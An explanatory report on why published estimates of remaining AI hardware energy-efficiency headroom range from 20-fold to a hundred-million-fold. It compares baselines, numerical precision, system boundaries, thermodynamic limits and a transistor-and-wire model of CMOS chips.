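# Why published estimates of remaining AI hardware headroom disagree

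## What a headroom estimate measures

AI hardware consists of the processors that train and run AI models, the memory beside them, and the wiring and switches that connect many processors into one system. Its energy efficiency is the amount of arithmetic it does per unit of electricity, usually measured in floating-point operations per joule (FLOP/J). A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Engineers have raised energy efficiency since the 1940s, though more slowly since about 2005. Headroom is the remaining improvement in energy efficiency, stated as a multiple of the hardware's current efficiency.

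Published headroom figures range from 20-fold to a hundred-million-fold. The chip designer AMD (2025) set a goal of a 20-fold gain between 2024 and 2030 for a full rack, the cabinet of linked processors that data centres install as a unit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) of the research group Epoch AI, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the room left in ordinary chip technology at about 200-fold. The U.S. Department of Energy, in *Department of Energy Announces Pledges from 21 Organizations* (2022), asked for a 1,000-fold gain over two decades under its Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) programme. Forethought, in the rough research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), arrived at about six orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), which is a millionfold. Shankar (2023), in *Maps for Energy Efficiency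 in Computing*, a set of slides from the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, wrote "up to 10^8", a hundred-million-fold.

| Source | Year | Headline figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 2025 | 20-fold by 2030 | Performance per watt of a whole rack |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023 | About 200-fold | FLOP/J, with 16-bit numbers |
| U.S. Department of Energy | 2022 | 1,000-fold over two decades | Energy efficiency of microelectronics, no single unit |
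| Forethought | 2025 | About 6 orders of magnitude | FLOP/J, with 8-bit numbers |
| Shankar | 2023 | Up to 10^8 | Energy use as a multiple of a thermodynamic limit |

The largest figure is five million times the smallest. Two of the rows come from work by Shankar, who also led the analysis for the Department of Energy's programme. Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024) set out that programme's draft plan in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*. His two figures differ by a factor of 100,000 but are consistent, because 10^8 is the gap between today's computers and a physical limit, while 1,000 is the programme's goal for improvement over twenty years.

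### A fraction with two movable parts

Headroom is a future or maximum level of efficiency divided by the efficiency of a baseline. The baseline is the present chip or system that the estimate starts from, including its date and the numerical precision it uses.

Suppose today's best chip does 2 trillion operations per joule, and physicists agree that no chip of its type can ever do more than 200 trillion. One analyst compares these two figures and gets 100-fold headroom. A second starts from the average chip now running in data centres, which does 0.5 trillion, and gets 400-fold. A third starts from the best chip but compares it with the chips manufacturers will be selling in 2030, which everybody expects to do 20 trillion, and gets 10-fold. The three analysts agree on every fact, but their estimates differ because they chose different baselines or endpoints.

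The choice of baseline among real chips causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Ho and colleagues used the H100, an AI processor that Nvidia launched in 2022, which performs 1.4 trillion operations per joule. The most efficient chip in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) is Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion. With the MTIA as the baseline, the 207-fold headroom that Ho and colleagues calculated falls to about 138-fold, though the limit is the same.

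Estimates of past gains also depend on the baseline. In a summary of their paper, Ho and colleagues say modern processors perform roughly a quadrillion times more computation per unit of energy than ENIAC, the American computer of 1946. In its *EES2 Pledge*, the U.S. Department of Energy credits microelectronics with more than a millionfold gain since the middle of the twentieth century. The two figures differ by nine orders of magnitude over about the same span of years, but both may well be right. ENIAC ran on vacuum tubes, while the Department starts from the transistor, and "more than a million" is only a lower bound.

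### Joules, switches and wires

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. The H100 draws 700 watts and completes about 10^15 operations per second. Dividing its operations per second by its watts gives 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Chip makers often quote trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W) instead. The seconds cancel, so this is the same quantity counted in trillions, and the H100 does 1.4 TOPS/W.

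The arithmetic happens in transistors, tiny switches that a voltage turns on or off. The H100 has 80 billion of them, and wires carry the result of one switch to the next. Transistors and wires both act as small tanks for electric charge. To turn a transistor on, the circuit pours charge onto its control terminal. To send a 1 down a wire, it has to fill the whole wire. Going back to 0 means draining the charge away, and what the charge loses on the way comes out as heat. Over one round of filling and draining, the loss is the charge times the voltage. Since the charge is itself the size of the tank (its capacitance, C) times the voltage, the voltage enters twice:

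Energy = charge × voltage = C × V²

A longer wire holds more charge, so sending a bit farther takes more energy. Wires on present chips have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues found that this figure stayed the same from 2007 to 2022 in the industry's own roadmaps. One millimetre of such wire at 0.7 volts therefore takes about 0.1 picojoules for each bit that charges and discharges it (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). A complete operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules by the same paper's accounting, so moving two bits one millimetre takes more energy than the operation.

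Voltage matters even more, because halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. For about three decades engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistor, and efficiency doubled roughly every two years. Kaarsberg and Shankar say this ended in 2005 or 2006. By then the voltage was so close to the level of random thermal noise that current leaked through switches meant to be off.

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor) technology, which pairs two opposite types of transistor so that when one conducts, the other blocks. An idle circuit therefore draws very little current, and most of the energy goes to switching. Estimating a limit for CMOS requires a more precise definition. Ho and colleagues define a CMOS processor as one that works digitally, represents information by electric charge, loses most of the stored energy as heat at each switch,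 keeps its memory separate from its logic, and contains no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. They classify anything that breaks one of those rules as beyond-CMOS, including chips that compute with analog signals or electron spin, do arithmetic inside the memory, or recover and reuse charge. Others draw the boundary elsewhere. Kaarsberg and Shankar list arithmetic inside memory among improvements to circuits and architecture, a category they mark as near-term.

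The number format determines how many bits a chip uses to store each number. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats with 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. With fewer bits per number, the chip has fewer switches to flip and fewer wires to charge, but the numbers are less precise. AI models still work fairly well at lower precision.

### Ceilings, projections and targets

A ceiling is the most improvement that physics or a given technology allows, whether or not anyone reaches it. Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling for CMOS. Their summary gives a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold, and they see an even chance that progress stops before it reaches about 200-fold. Forethought's and Shankar's figures are higher ceilings because they come from thermodynamics and leave out the limits of CMOS. Forethought works from the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, which is about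 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The numbers on Shankar's map, as SLAC explains them, are ratios between the energy that some part of computing uses and the thermodynamic limit at 300 kelvin.

A projection is an estimate of what will be achieved by a given date. AMD's 20-fold figure is a projection because the company based it on its own product plans up to 2030.

A target is what an organisation has set out to reach. The clearest example in the table is the Department of Energy's 1,000-fold target, which is ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024) at one every two years, a pace the industry once kept. Kaarsberg and Shankar write that their roadmap is not "a plan or even a forecast".

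The labels can overlap. In AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*, the 20-fold goal is both a target and a projection, and the company reports its progress against a yearly line. It reports an estimated 4-fold gain by 2026, compared with 3.2-fold on the line. Anyone will be able to check AMD's 20-fold figure in 2030, but the ceiling of Ho and colleagues can be proved wrong only if somebody builds a CMOS chip that beats it. If the true limit is far lower, even decades of chips that fall well short of the ceiling would not quite prove it.

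### Four choices behind the gap

Four choices account for most of the distance between the rows of the table.

The metric is the quantity an estimator chooses to count. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100, but only about 37 times the performance per dollar. Two estimates can also give the same figure for different metrics. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), an academic vision paper, gives the same 1,000-fold figure as the Department of Energy, over ten years instead of twenty. But the paper uses "intelligence per joule", meaning useful task performance per unit of energy, so a better algorithm counts as a gain even if the chip does not change.

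Precision is the number of bits in each number, and a careless comparison across formats can outweigh years of engineering. Ho and colleagues first calculated a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. Divide that by the H100's 16-bit baseline and the headroom seems to be about 3,400-fold. They converted the ceiling to 16 bits before dividing, which is how they got 207. The appendix to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) has a more extreme pair, with Nvidia's A100 at 0.78 TOPS/W in FP16 and a research chip from 2018 at 250 TOPS/W with 1-bit numbers. (The two chips differ in much else, of course.)

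The system boundary determines which parts count toward the energy total: the arithmetic circuit alone, the chip, the chip with its memory, or the rack. Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching a bit from main memory outside the chip takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes 80 picojoules, some 500 times the energy of the operation that uses it, so an estimate that includes memory measures something very different from one that covers only the arithmetic circuit. AMD sets its boundary at the rack, which includes the fans and pumps inside but excludes the cooling plant outside.

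The estimates differ most in how much credit they give to beyond-CMOS technology. Ho and colleagues exclude it by definition. Forethought rounds their 200-fold estimate to two orders of magnitude for the present type of chip, then adds about four more for technology that approaches the Landauer limit. The second and fourth rows of the table therefore agree about CMOS, although their totals differ by about four orders of magnitude. The Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information, which reversible computing avoids. According to Sandia News, published by Sandia National Laboratories in the US, reversible computing is the only unconventional approach that could take low-level digital computing far past the thermal limits of conventional chips.

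### Who uses the answer

Forecasters of AI compute need a headroom estimate to say how large a training run could ever become. Ho and colleagues considered an extreme case, a year-long run that uses as much energy as the whole world did in 2021, about 5 × 10^20 joules. At their estimated efficiency limit for 16-bit operations, the run would complete around 10^35 operations, roughly ten billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. At the H100's efficiency, it would complete a little under 10^33. For now, electricity adds little to the cost of computing, since five years of electricity for an H100 came to about a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price in 2023. But if chips keep getting cheaper, the price of electricity will set a minimum cost of computing.

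Energy planners have a more immediate interest in headroom. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, while demand for computing grows faster. The longer the 40% rate lasts, the fewer power stations the industry will need. The Department of Energy's programme exists largely because demand is outpacing efficiency, and its 1,000-fold target is meant to slow the growth in electricity use.

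Headroom estimates are also used in arguments about how far AI could progress. Forethought considers a feedback loop in which AI systems design better software and better chips. It counts about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement from software and 6 from chips, 18 in all. If chips never leave CMOS, the total falls to 14, which is ten thousand times less.

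## Estimates derived from thermodynamic limits

The millionfold and hundred-millionfold figures come from comparing today's chips with the Landauer limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

Energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

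A memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers its entropy, which measures the number of possible states on a logarithmic scale, by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics says total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. Cooling the chip does not lower this limit on total energy use because, as the engineer Michael Frank points out in *Reversible Computing*, the relevant T is the temperature of wherever the heat finally ends up, such as the atmosphere.

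This minimum energy applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses some because three of its four possible inputs give an output of 0. A NOT gate loses none because its input can be recovered from its output. Moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum either, though it takes a lot of energy on a real chip. Conventional processors constantly erase information because each new result overwrites an old one.

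### Forethought's calculation

One joule pays for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures at the Landauer limit, which Forethought rounds down to 3 × 10^20. To turn erasures into arithmetic, it assumes that one operation on 8-bit numbers erases 10 bits. The rest is division:

3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J

3 × 10^19 ÷ 10^13 (today's chips) = 3 × 10^6, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude

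The headline rounds this to six orders of magnitude. Forethought says it is less confident than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the companion paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), gives the same figure in a table whose column heading includes the caveat "Numbers are very rough!"

The baseline of 10^13 FLOP/J is a little high for 2022 hardware, but correcting it barely changes the estimate. Ho and colleagues assume that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J for 16-bit numbers would become about 5.6 × 10^12 for 8-bit numbers. Using that baseline raises the estimated headroom from 6.5 to 6.7 orders of magnitude. The other two inputs, the number of erasures and the energy each one takes, affect the estimate much more.

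### How many bits an operation erases

An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one 8-bit number erases at least 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate results and rounds up to 10 bits.

Others who count this way get similar numbers. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post, puts the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at under 16 erasures. In a forum comment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives at least 16 for 16-bit numbers, as Forethought's method would, but adds that an operation on present hardware takes more like 100,000 erasures.

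Most of that difference comes from the intermediate results. Ho and colleagues describe a 4-bit integer multiplier made of 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders (an adder is a small circuit that sums two or three bits). By their transistor counts, a full adder amounts to five gates and a half adder to two, so the whole circuit has 64 gates. Each multiplication overwrites the output bits of the previous one at every gate, so the multiplier erases roughly 64 bits each time, whereas comparing inputs with outputs gives only 4. The same layout for 8-bit numbers has 320 gates, so it erases about 320 bits, 32 times what Forethought assumed. This count is rough. A floating-point multiplier is somewhat smaller because it adds exponents instead of multiplying them, but a complete operation usually includes an addition as well.

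A machine could get down to 10 erasures only if it carried out nearly all the steps inside the multiplier without losing information and erased just the leftover bits at the end. This is essentially reversible computing, but Forethought gives 10 as a rough estimate for non-reversible computing, so the assumption is more generous than it looks.

Christiano's estimate of 100,000 bit erasures per operation includes the chip activity around the multiplier. It is consistent with the H100, which by Ho and colleagues' count has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, though only a fraction of them switch. If future operations still erased 100,000 bits each, and every erasure reached the Landauer limit, the headroom above Forethought's baseline would be 300-fold.

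### Why reliable switching takes more energy

Heat makes the charges in a circuit jitter. An energy barrier keeps a stored bit in place, and the jitter occasionally carries the bit over it. For a barrier of height E, the chance of an error is roughly e^(-E/kT). Put in the Landauer energy, kT ln 2, and the chance is one half, so the bit is no better than a coin toss. *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* turns the formula around to get the energy that a simple switch needs for a given error probability p:

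Energy = kT ln(1/p)

The acceptable error probability p depends on how often the chip switches. The H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and perhaps a tenth of its 80 billion transistors switch on each tick, so there are about 1.5 × 10^19 chances of an error every second. For one error a year, p must be around 2 × 10^-27, and the formula gives 61 kT, almost 90 times the Landauer limit. Frank uses a round 100 kT. Ho and colleagues allow one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) gives a minimum for a practical switch that is about twice the simple formula's.

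AI models tolerate some noise, so perhaps AI chips could use less energy. If one error in a thousand were acceptable, the formula gives 7 kT, about 10 times the Landauer limit. Accepting more errors would not save much more. *Beyond Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relations* (2021) derives a floor of 2.8 kT per bit for abrupt switching, four times the Landauer limit, even when the output is almost pure noise. Error correction does not help much either. Frank's *Introduction to Reversible Computing* argues that error-correcting codes save no energy, because what matters is the total energy of the encoded bit. Agarwal, Cook and colleagues, in *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory*, found new correction methods that lower the energy limit, but only by about a factor of two.

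Sources disagree about whether this margin is a physical requirement or a result of engineering. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that it is a result of engineering, because a device can recover part of the energy that holds a bit in place, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit. The writer it criticises replied that every conventional computer dissipates all of that energy. Both are right, but about different machines. In principle, a switch that follows a very specific sequence of steps can be fully reliable while dissipating only kT ln 2, whereas one that is simply pushed from one state to the other dissipates the full kT ln(1/p).

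Experiments with colloidal particles, trapped ions and tiny magnets have confirmed the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) tested DRAM, the standard main memory of computers, and found that its cells used more energy than the limit even when erased so slowly that time was effectively unlimited, because they could not start out in thermal equilibrium. The cells also became less efficient as the erasures became more reliable. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) points out that any calculation that finishes in a finite time must use more than the Landauer energy, since reaching the limit would require staying in equilibrium throughout.

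### The headroom with each assumption changed

The table keeps Forethought's method and its baseline of 10^13 FLOP/J, and changes the other inputs.

| Erasures per 8-bit operation | Energy per erasure, as a multiple of the Landauer limit | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Headroom | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (as published) | 1 | 3 × 10^19 | 3,000,000-fold | 6.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.9 × 10^19 | 1,900,000-fold | 6.3 |
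| 10 | 10 | 3 × 10^18 | 300,000-fold | 5.5 |
| 320 | 1 | 9.4 × 10^17 | 94,000-fold | 5.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 × 10^17 | 30,000-fold | 4.5 |
| 320 | 10 | 9.4 × 10^16 | 9,400-fold | 4.0 |
| 320 | 100 | 9.4 × 10^15 | 940-fold | 3.0 |

The last row describes a machine that erases bits and switches transistors as present chips do, and it leaves less than half of the original 6.5 orders of magnitude. That machine has no wires or control circuits. Ho and colleagues' model includes them, and its ceiling, converted to 8 bits, is about an eighth of the figure in that row. Most of the four orders of magnitude that Forethought adds beyond CMOS therefore depend on machines that recover their charge and lose almost no information.

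Another apparent conflict arises because estimates count different kinds of operation. *A path toward ultra-low-energy computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) says that computers were then using only 100 to 10,000 times a limit of roughly kT per operation. That is two to four orders of magnitude, far less than Forethought's 6.5. But the paper must be counting single elementary steps of logic, because even the H100, launched six years later, uses about 170 million kT for one 16-bit floating-point operation.

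### Shankar's figures for bits, instructions and applications

*Energy Estimates Across Layers of Computing* (Shankar, 2023) divides computing into levels and compares the energy use of each with a thermodynamic limit. The limit it uses is kT, or 4.14 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, without the factor of ln 2 in the Landauer limit. Its ratios are therefore about 30% smaller than they would be against the Landauer limit, a trivial difference at this scale.

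| What the energy pays for | Energy in joules | Multiple of kT |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one transistor (one bit) | 2.9 × 10^-19 | 69 |
| One floating-point instruction | 10^-12 to 10^-11 | 2.4 × 10^8 to 2.4 × 10^9 |
| Training one language model (one application) | 6 × 10^6 to 3 × 10^13 | 10^27 to 10^34 |

Little headroom remains at the bit level. Shankar's transistor uses almost exactly 100 times the Landauer limit, about what reliable switching requires. A whole logic gate uses far more, at least 10^-16 joules by Ho and colleagues' estimate. Most of the waste occurs between the transistor level and the instruction level, and Shankar attributes part of it to fetching, storing and moving data.

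Shankar's slides give a headroom of "up to 10^8" for microelectronic systems. The same map shows 10^6 to 10^8 for computing inspired by nature and 10^4 to 10^7 for quantum computing. The slides do not derive the 10^8, but it is close to the ratio for a 16-bit instruction, about 240 million. If that is where it comes from, no irreversible machine could achieve it, because dividing 10^-12 joules by 10^8 leaves 10^-20 joules per instruction, and erasing the 16 bits that a 16-bit operation must lose takes at least 4.6 × 10^-20 joules.

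In a 2023 article for an IEEE sustainability initiative, Shankar and Kaarsberg wrote that energy could fall "over a million times". That figure covers savings "from atoms to algorithms", so part of it comes from better software and would not increase a chip's FLOP/J. It doesn't contradict the 10^8 estimate, because "over a million" is a minimum and "up to 10^8" is a maximum.

A third set of numbers concerns transistor density, not energy. Russell (2022), in *ANL Special Colloquium on The Future of Computing*, reported a talk in which Shankar said that five to 14 doublings were left beyond 10-nanometre technology. Fourteen doublings would take transistors down to the diameter of a hydrogen atom, and nine to that of a silicon atom. Five is the realistic number, because beyond that too many of the atoms lie on the surface and the material stops behaving like silicon. The hydrogen figure fits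 doublings of density, since a hydrogen atom is about 0.1 nanometres across, a hundredth of 10 nanometres, so about 10,000 times as many transistors of that size would fit into the same area, which is 13 or 14 doublings. Reading them as doublings of energy efficiency would give a headroom of 32-fold to 16,000-fold, which Shankar never claimed. His 2023 paper found that newer manufacturing technology does not by itself lower the energy of an instruction.

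The largest ratio in that paper is the 27 to 36 orders of magnitude between the physical limits and the energy used by whole applications, such as training a language model, simulating the Covid virus, or mining a bitcoin. This ratio should not count as headroom, because nobody could train a language model with the energy of a single thermal fluctuation. The ratio is so large mainly because training takes up to 3 × 10^24 operations. Shankar concludes from these figures that algorithms and software offer the most room for saving energy. That may be true, but the size of the ratio is weak evidence for it, since the ratio would be enormous even if every algorithm were already as good as possible.

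### Markov's case that the limits are loose

In *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, a 2014 review in *Nature*, the computer engineer Igor Markov questioned how useful such limits are. He distinguished tight limits, which obstruct progress, from loose ones, which are too far away for engineers to run into. He classed the Landauer limit as loose because 2.85 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit is almost nothing next to the power used by chips at the time, which had about a billion gates and drew between 0.1 and 100 watts. Wires and the amplifiers along them, which do no computing, accounted for 30% to 60% of the energy. Other limits were looser still. Two calculations from basic physical constants gave Moore's law another 150 and another 600 years, while the industry consensus was 10 to 20.

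Markov also showed that engineers can get around limits that look tight. The diffraction limit of optics suggests that lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres cannot print features smaller than about 69 nanometres, but manufacturers used them to make 14-nanometre chips by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out right. He concluded that some limits are "hopelessly loose and can be ignored", and that reasonably tight ones are rare.

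Forethought's estimate supports his view, since two realistic changes removed 3.5 of its 6.5 orders of magnitude. Recent papers treat the limit similarly. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on the Landauer scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), which describes a chip design for robots, uses the switching energy of transistors as the more realistic floor. Ratios on this scale still appear, however. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a computer driven by thermal noise would recognise a handwritten digit with less than a ten-millionth of the energy a digital chip would use. The estimate compares the energy of a typical digital multiplication, about a picojoule, with the theoretical energy scales of a machine that had only been simulated. Practical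 overheads typically raise such ideal energy figures by many orders of magnitude.

Markov's argument is weaker for single switches, because the Landauer limit plus the reliability margin is close to the energy transistors already use to switch. According to Frank's slides, published by Sandia National Laboratories (2023), conventional CMOS is only about ten times away from its ultimate low-level limits.

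*The Future of Computing* (Frank, 2005) made an earlier forecast from the same limit. It put the 100 kT level about 100 times below the transistors of the day. With performance doubling every year and a half, that left about ten years, so Frank expected conventional devices to stop improving by about 2015. If the 2005 and 2023 figures measure the same distance, transistors improved by a factor of ten in 18 years, while Frank had expected a factor of 100 in ten years. The limit still stands, but the forecast failed because the doublings slowed long before transistors reached it.

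## Estimates built up from transistors and wires

Frank's 2005 forecast started from the energy of a single switch. A chip also has to charge the wires between its switches, and earlier work on the limits of CMOS mostly neglected them. Ho and colleagues counted both. Their model adds up the energy of one arithmetic operation like this:

Energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

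The second half is the energy needed to charge and discharge every wire the operation uses, which is C × V² per wire. One divided by the total gives FLOP/J. Nobody knows the true minimum of any of the six inputs, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range.

### Where the ranges come from

Ho and colleagues assumed an energy per switch of 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, or about 7 to 240 kT. Earlier papers had put the minimum between 3 × 10^-20 and 6 × 10^-19 joules by adding a reliability margin to the Landauer limit, and Ho and colleagues raised the upper end slightly. The midpoint of their range on a logarithmic scale is about 42 kT. By the simple error formula, limiting a chip like the H100 to one error a year would take 61 kT per switch, so switches in more than half of the range on that scale would make errors more often, though AI can tolerate some errors.

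Ho and colleagues estimate the number of transistor switches per operation from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. The circuit needs 368 transistors, which they reduce to 300 because a circuit designed as one piece can usually save a few. Their low estimate is 30 switches per operation, because only about a tenth of the transistors on a working chip switch on any tick of the clock. Their high estimate is 3,000, which assumes that the circuitry controlling the calculation raises the transistor count tenfold and that every transistor switches. They base the tenfold increase on the H100, which has 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation. They guess that at least a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, which is about ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

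Each switch has to charge at least one wire, so the number of wires has the same range, 30 to 3,000.

Wire capacitance ranges from today's 2 picofarads per centimetre at the pessimistic end to a tenth of that at the optimistic end. A tenfold cut would be hard to get. Better insulation between the wires can reduce capacitance by a factor of about four at most, because the traditional insulator, silicon dioxide, has a dielectric constant of about 4 and empty space has 1. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Spacing the wires farther apart makes the chip larger, so signals have farther to travel, and at the H100's clock speed even light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle.

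Wire length was the hardest input to estimate. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's 700 watts by its clock rate to get the energy per clock cycle, assumed that all of it goes into wires at 1 volt, and found that each switching transistor charges about 240 nanometres of wire. That is five times the spacing between neighbouring transistors in the most advanced manufacturing process of the time, and they assumed the factor of five would hold as transistors shrink. The industry's roadmap expects a spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037, which gives 190 nanometres of wire, and a transistor 2.5 nanometres wide would give 12.5 nanometres. The choice of 1 volt is a bit odd, since the same paper puts today's voltage at about 0.7, which would raise the H100 figure to nearly 490 nanometres. On the other hand, some of the 700 watts must go into things other than wires, which lowers the figure.

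Ho and colleagues chose a voltage range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, and a circuit built from such transistors would use the energy it saved to correct errors. Studies of real circuits found the lowest energy use near 0.2 volts, because leakage accounts for a growing share below that. Other engineers argue that a useful chip needs at least 0.5 volts. Ho and colleagues set the lower limit to include the 0.2-volt results but exclude the theoretical minimum, and the upper limit to match the industry roadmap's projection.

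### From six ranges to one ceiling

With the ranges fixed, Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the energy, and repeats this many times. They drew the values on a logarithmic scale, so that a switch count between 30 and 300 is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Some inputs are probably correlated (a shorter wire may come with a lower voltage, for example), but nobody knows how strongly or in which direction, so the simulation also draws the strength and direction at random. Ho and colleagues call this crude, but without it the estimate would look more certain than it is.

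The simulated ceilings centre on 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. With every input at its midpoint, the formula gives 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP/J, about twice as much, and the energy is split almost evenly between transistors and wires. The simulated figure is lower because in most draws either the transistors or the wires use much more energy than the other, and the larger amount determines the total.

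Converting the simulated ceiling to 16 bits gives the 207-fold headroom:

4.7 × 10^15 ÷ 16 = 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 16 bits

2.9 × 10^14 ÷ 1.4 × 10^12 (the H100) = 207

A factor of five either side of 207 is about 40-fold to 1,040-fold. This is nearly the same as the summary's range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold, so that range covers roughly two-thirds of the simulated outcomes. The simulation gives about a one in six chance that the ceiling is under 40-fold, and the same chance that it is over 1,000-fold.

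The next table shows how the headroom changes when one input at a time is set to each end of its range and the others stay at their midpoints. With every input at its midpoint, the headroom is about 410-fold.

| Input | Pessimistic end | Optimistic end | Headroom at pessimistic end | Headroom at optimistic end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches (and wires) per 4-bit operation | 3,000 | 30 | 41-fold | 4,100-fold |
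| Voltage | 0.6 V | 0.1 V | 115-fold | 720-fold |
| Energy per switch | 10^-18 J | 3 × 10^-20 J | 124-fold | 690-fold |
| Wire length per switch | 190 nm | 12.5 nm | 165-fold | 670-fold |
| Wire capacitance | 2 pF/cm | 0.2 pF/cm | 194-fold | 640-fold |
| All of them together | | | 1-fold | 45,000-fold |

The number of transistors an operation needs matters by far the most, because it multiplies both halves of the formula. It is also the input that depends least on physics, because it is mostly determined by how much control circuitry designers can remove. They can remove more from a chip that does only one kind of arithmetic than from one that has to do many.

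The bottom row is a useful check on the model. With every input at its pessimistic end, the model gives 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits, which the H100 already achieves. With every input at its optimistic end, the result is hard to take literally, because each wire would hold about a sixth of an electron. At the midpoints a wire holds about five electrons, compared with around 300 on the H100 by the paper's estimate. The paper's table also lists 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J as the best case for wires alone, but its inputs give ten times that, and the text elsewhere uses the higher figure.

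If wires and voltages only reach what the industry roadmap projects for 2037 (unchanged capacitance, 190 nanometres per switch and 0.6 volts) and the other inputs stay at their midpoints, the headroom is about 11-fold. Most of the 207-fold headroom therefore depends on wires and voltages improving well beyond the roadmap. They may well do so, since the roadmap ends in 2037 and physics allows further improvement after that.

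### What the model leaves out

Ho and colleagues left out several sources of energy use because they are small. Storing bits takes very little energy, and the brief short circuit while a gate switches adds at most 50%. They also left out leakage. At the leakage rates of older, flat transistors, the H100's 80 billion transistors would lose 520 watts while idle. Modern FinFETs, in which the current runs through a raised fin that the control terminal wraps around, would lose about a hundredth of a watt. Leaving out leakage is therefore fair at today's voltages. It is less fair at 0.1 volts, since the studies that found a minimum near 0.2 volts did so because of leakage. Ho and colleagues name this as something to improve.

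Memory is the largest omission. The model counts only the wires inside the arithmetic circuit and assumes that the two numbers to multiply are already there. At the model's ceiling, a 4-bit operation takes about 0.2 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). With the midpoint wires, sending four bits 14 micrometres would take the same energy, and the H100 is nearly 30 millimetres across. Fetching one bit from main memory at today's 5 picojoules would take as much energy as about 23,000 of these operations. A real chip would fall far short of the ceiling unless it reused each number a great many times close to where it arrived.

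Other omissions lower the estimate. The paper's definition of CMOS excludes adiabatic logic, which charges and drains circuits slowly enough to recover most of the energy. It also excludes optical links and some exotic insulators that would amplify a low voltage. Ho and colleagues call the paper a first pass for others to improve on. They published their code, so anyone can change an input range and rerun the simulation.

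### How precision changes the answer

Converting from 4 to 16 bits divides the ceiling by 16, so the figure of 207 depends on how energy grows with the number of bits.

Ho and colleagues used a square rule, under which doubling the number of bits quadruples the work of multiplying. In long multiplication, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other and add up the results, so two four-digit numbers need 16 small products. In binary, each small product takes one AND gate, so two 8-bit numbers need 64 AND gates and two 16-bit numbers need 256. With the adders included, the same layout takes 368 transistors at 4 bits and 8,000 at 16, nearly 22 times as many. Dividing by 16 therefore slightly understates the reduction in transistors from using 4 bits instead of 16.

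The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length in bits. A sixteen-bit number needs four times as many wire charges as a four-bit number, so moving it takes four times as much energy.

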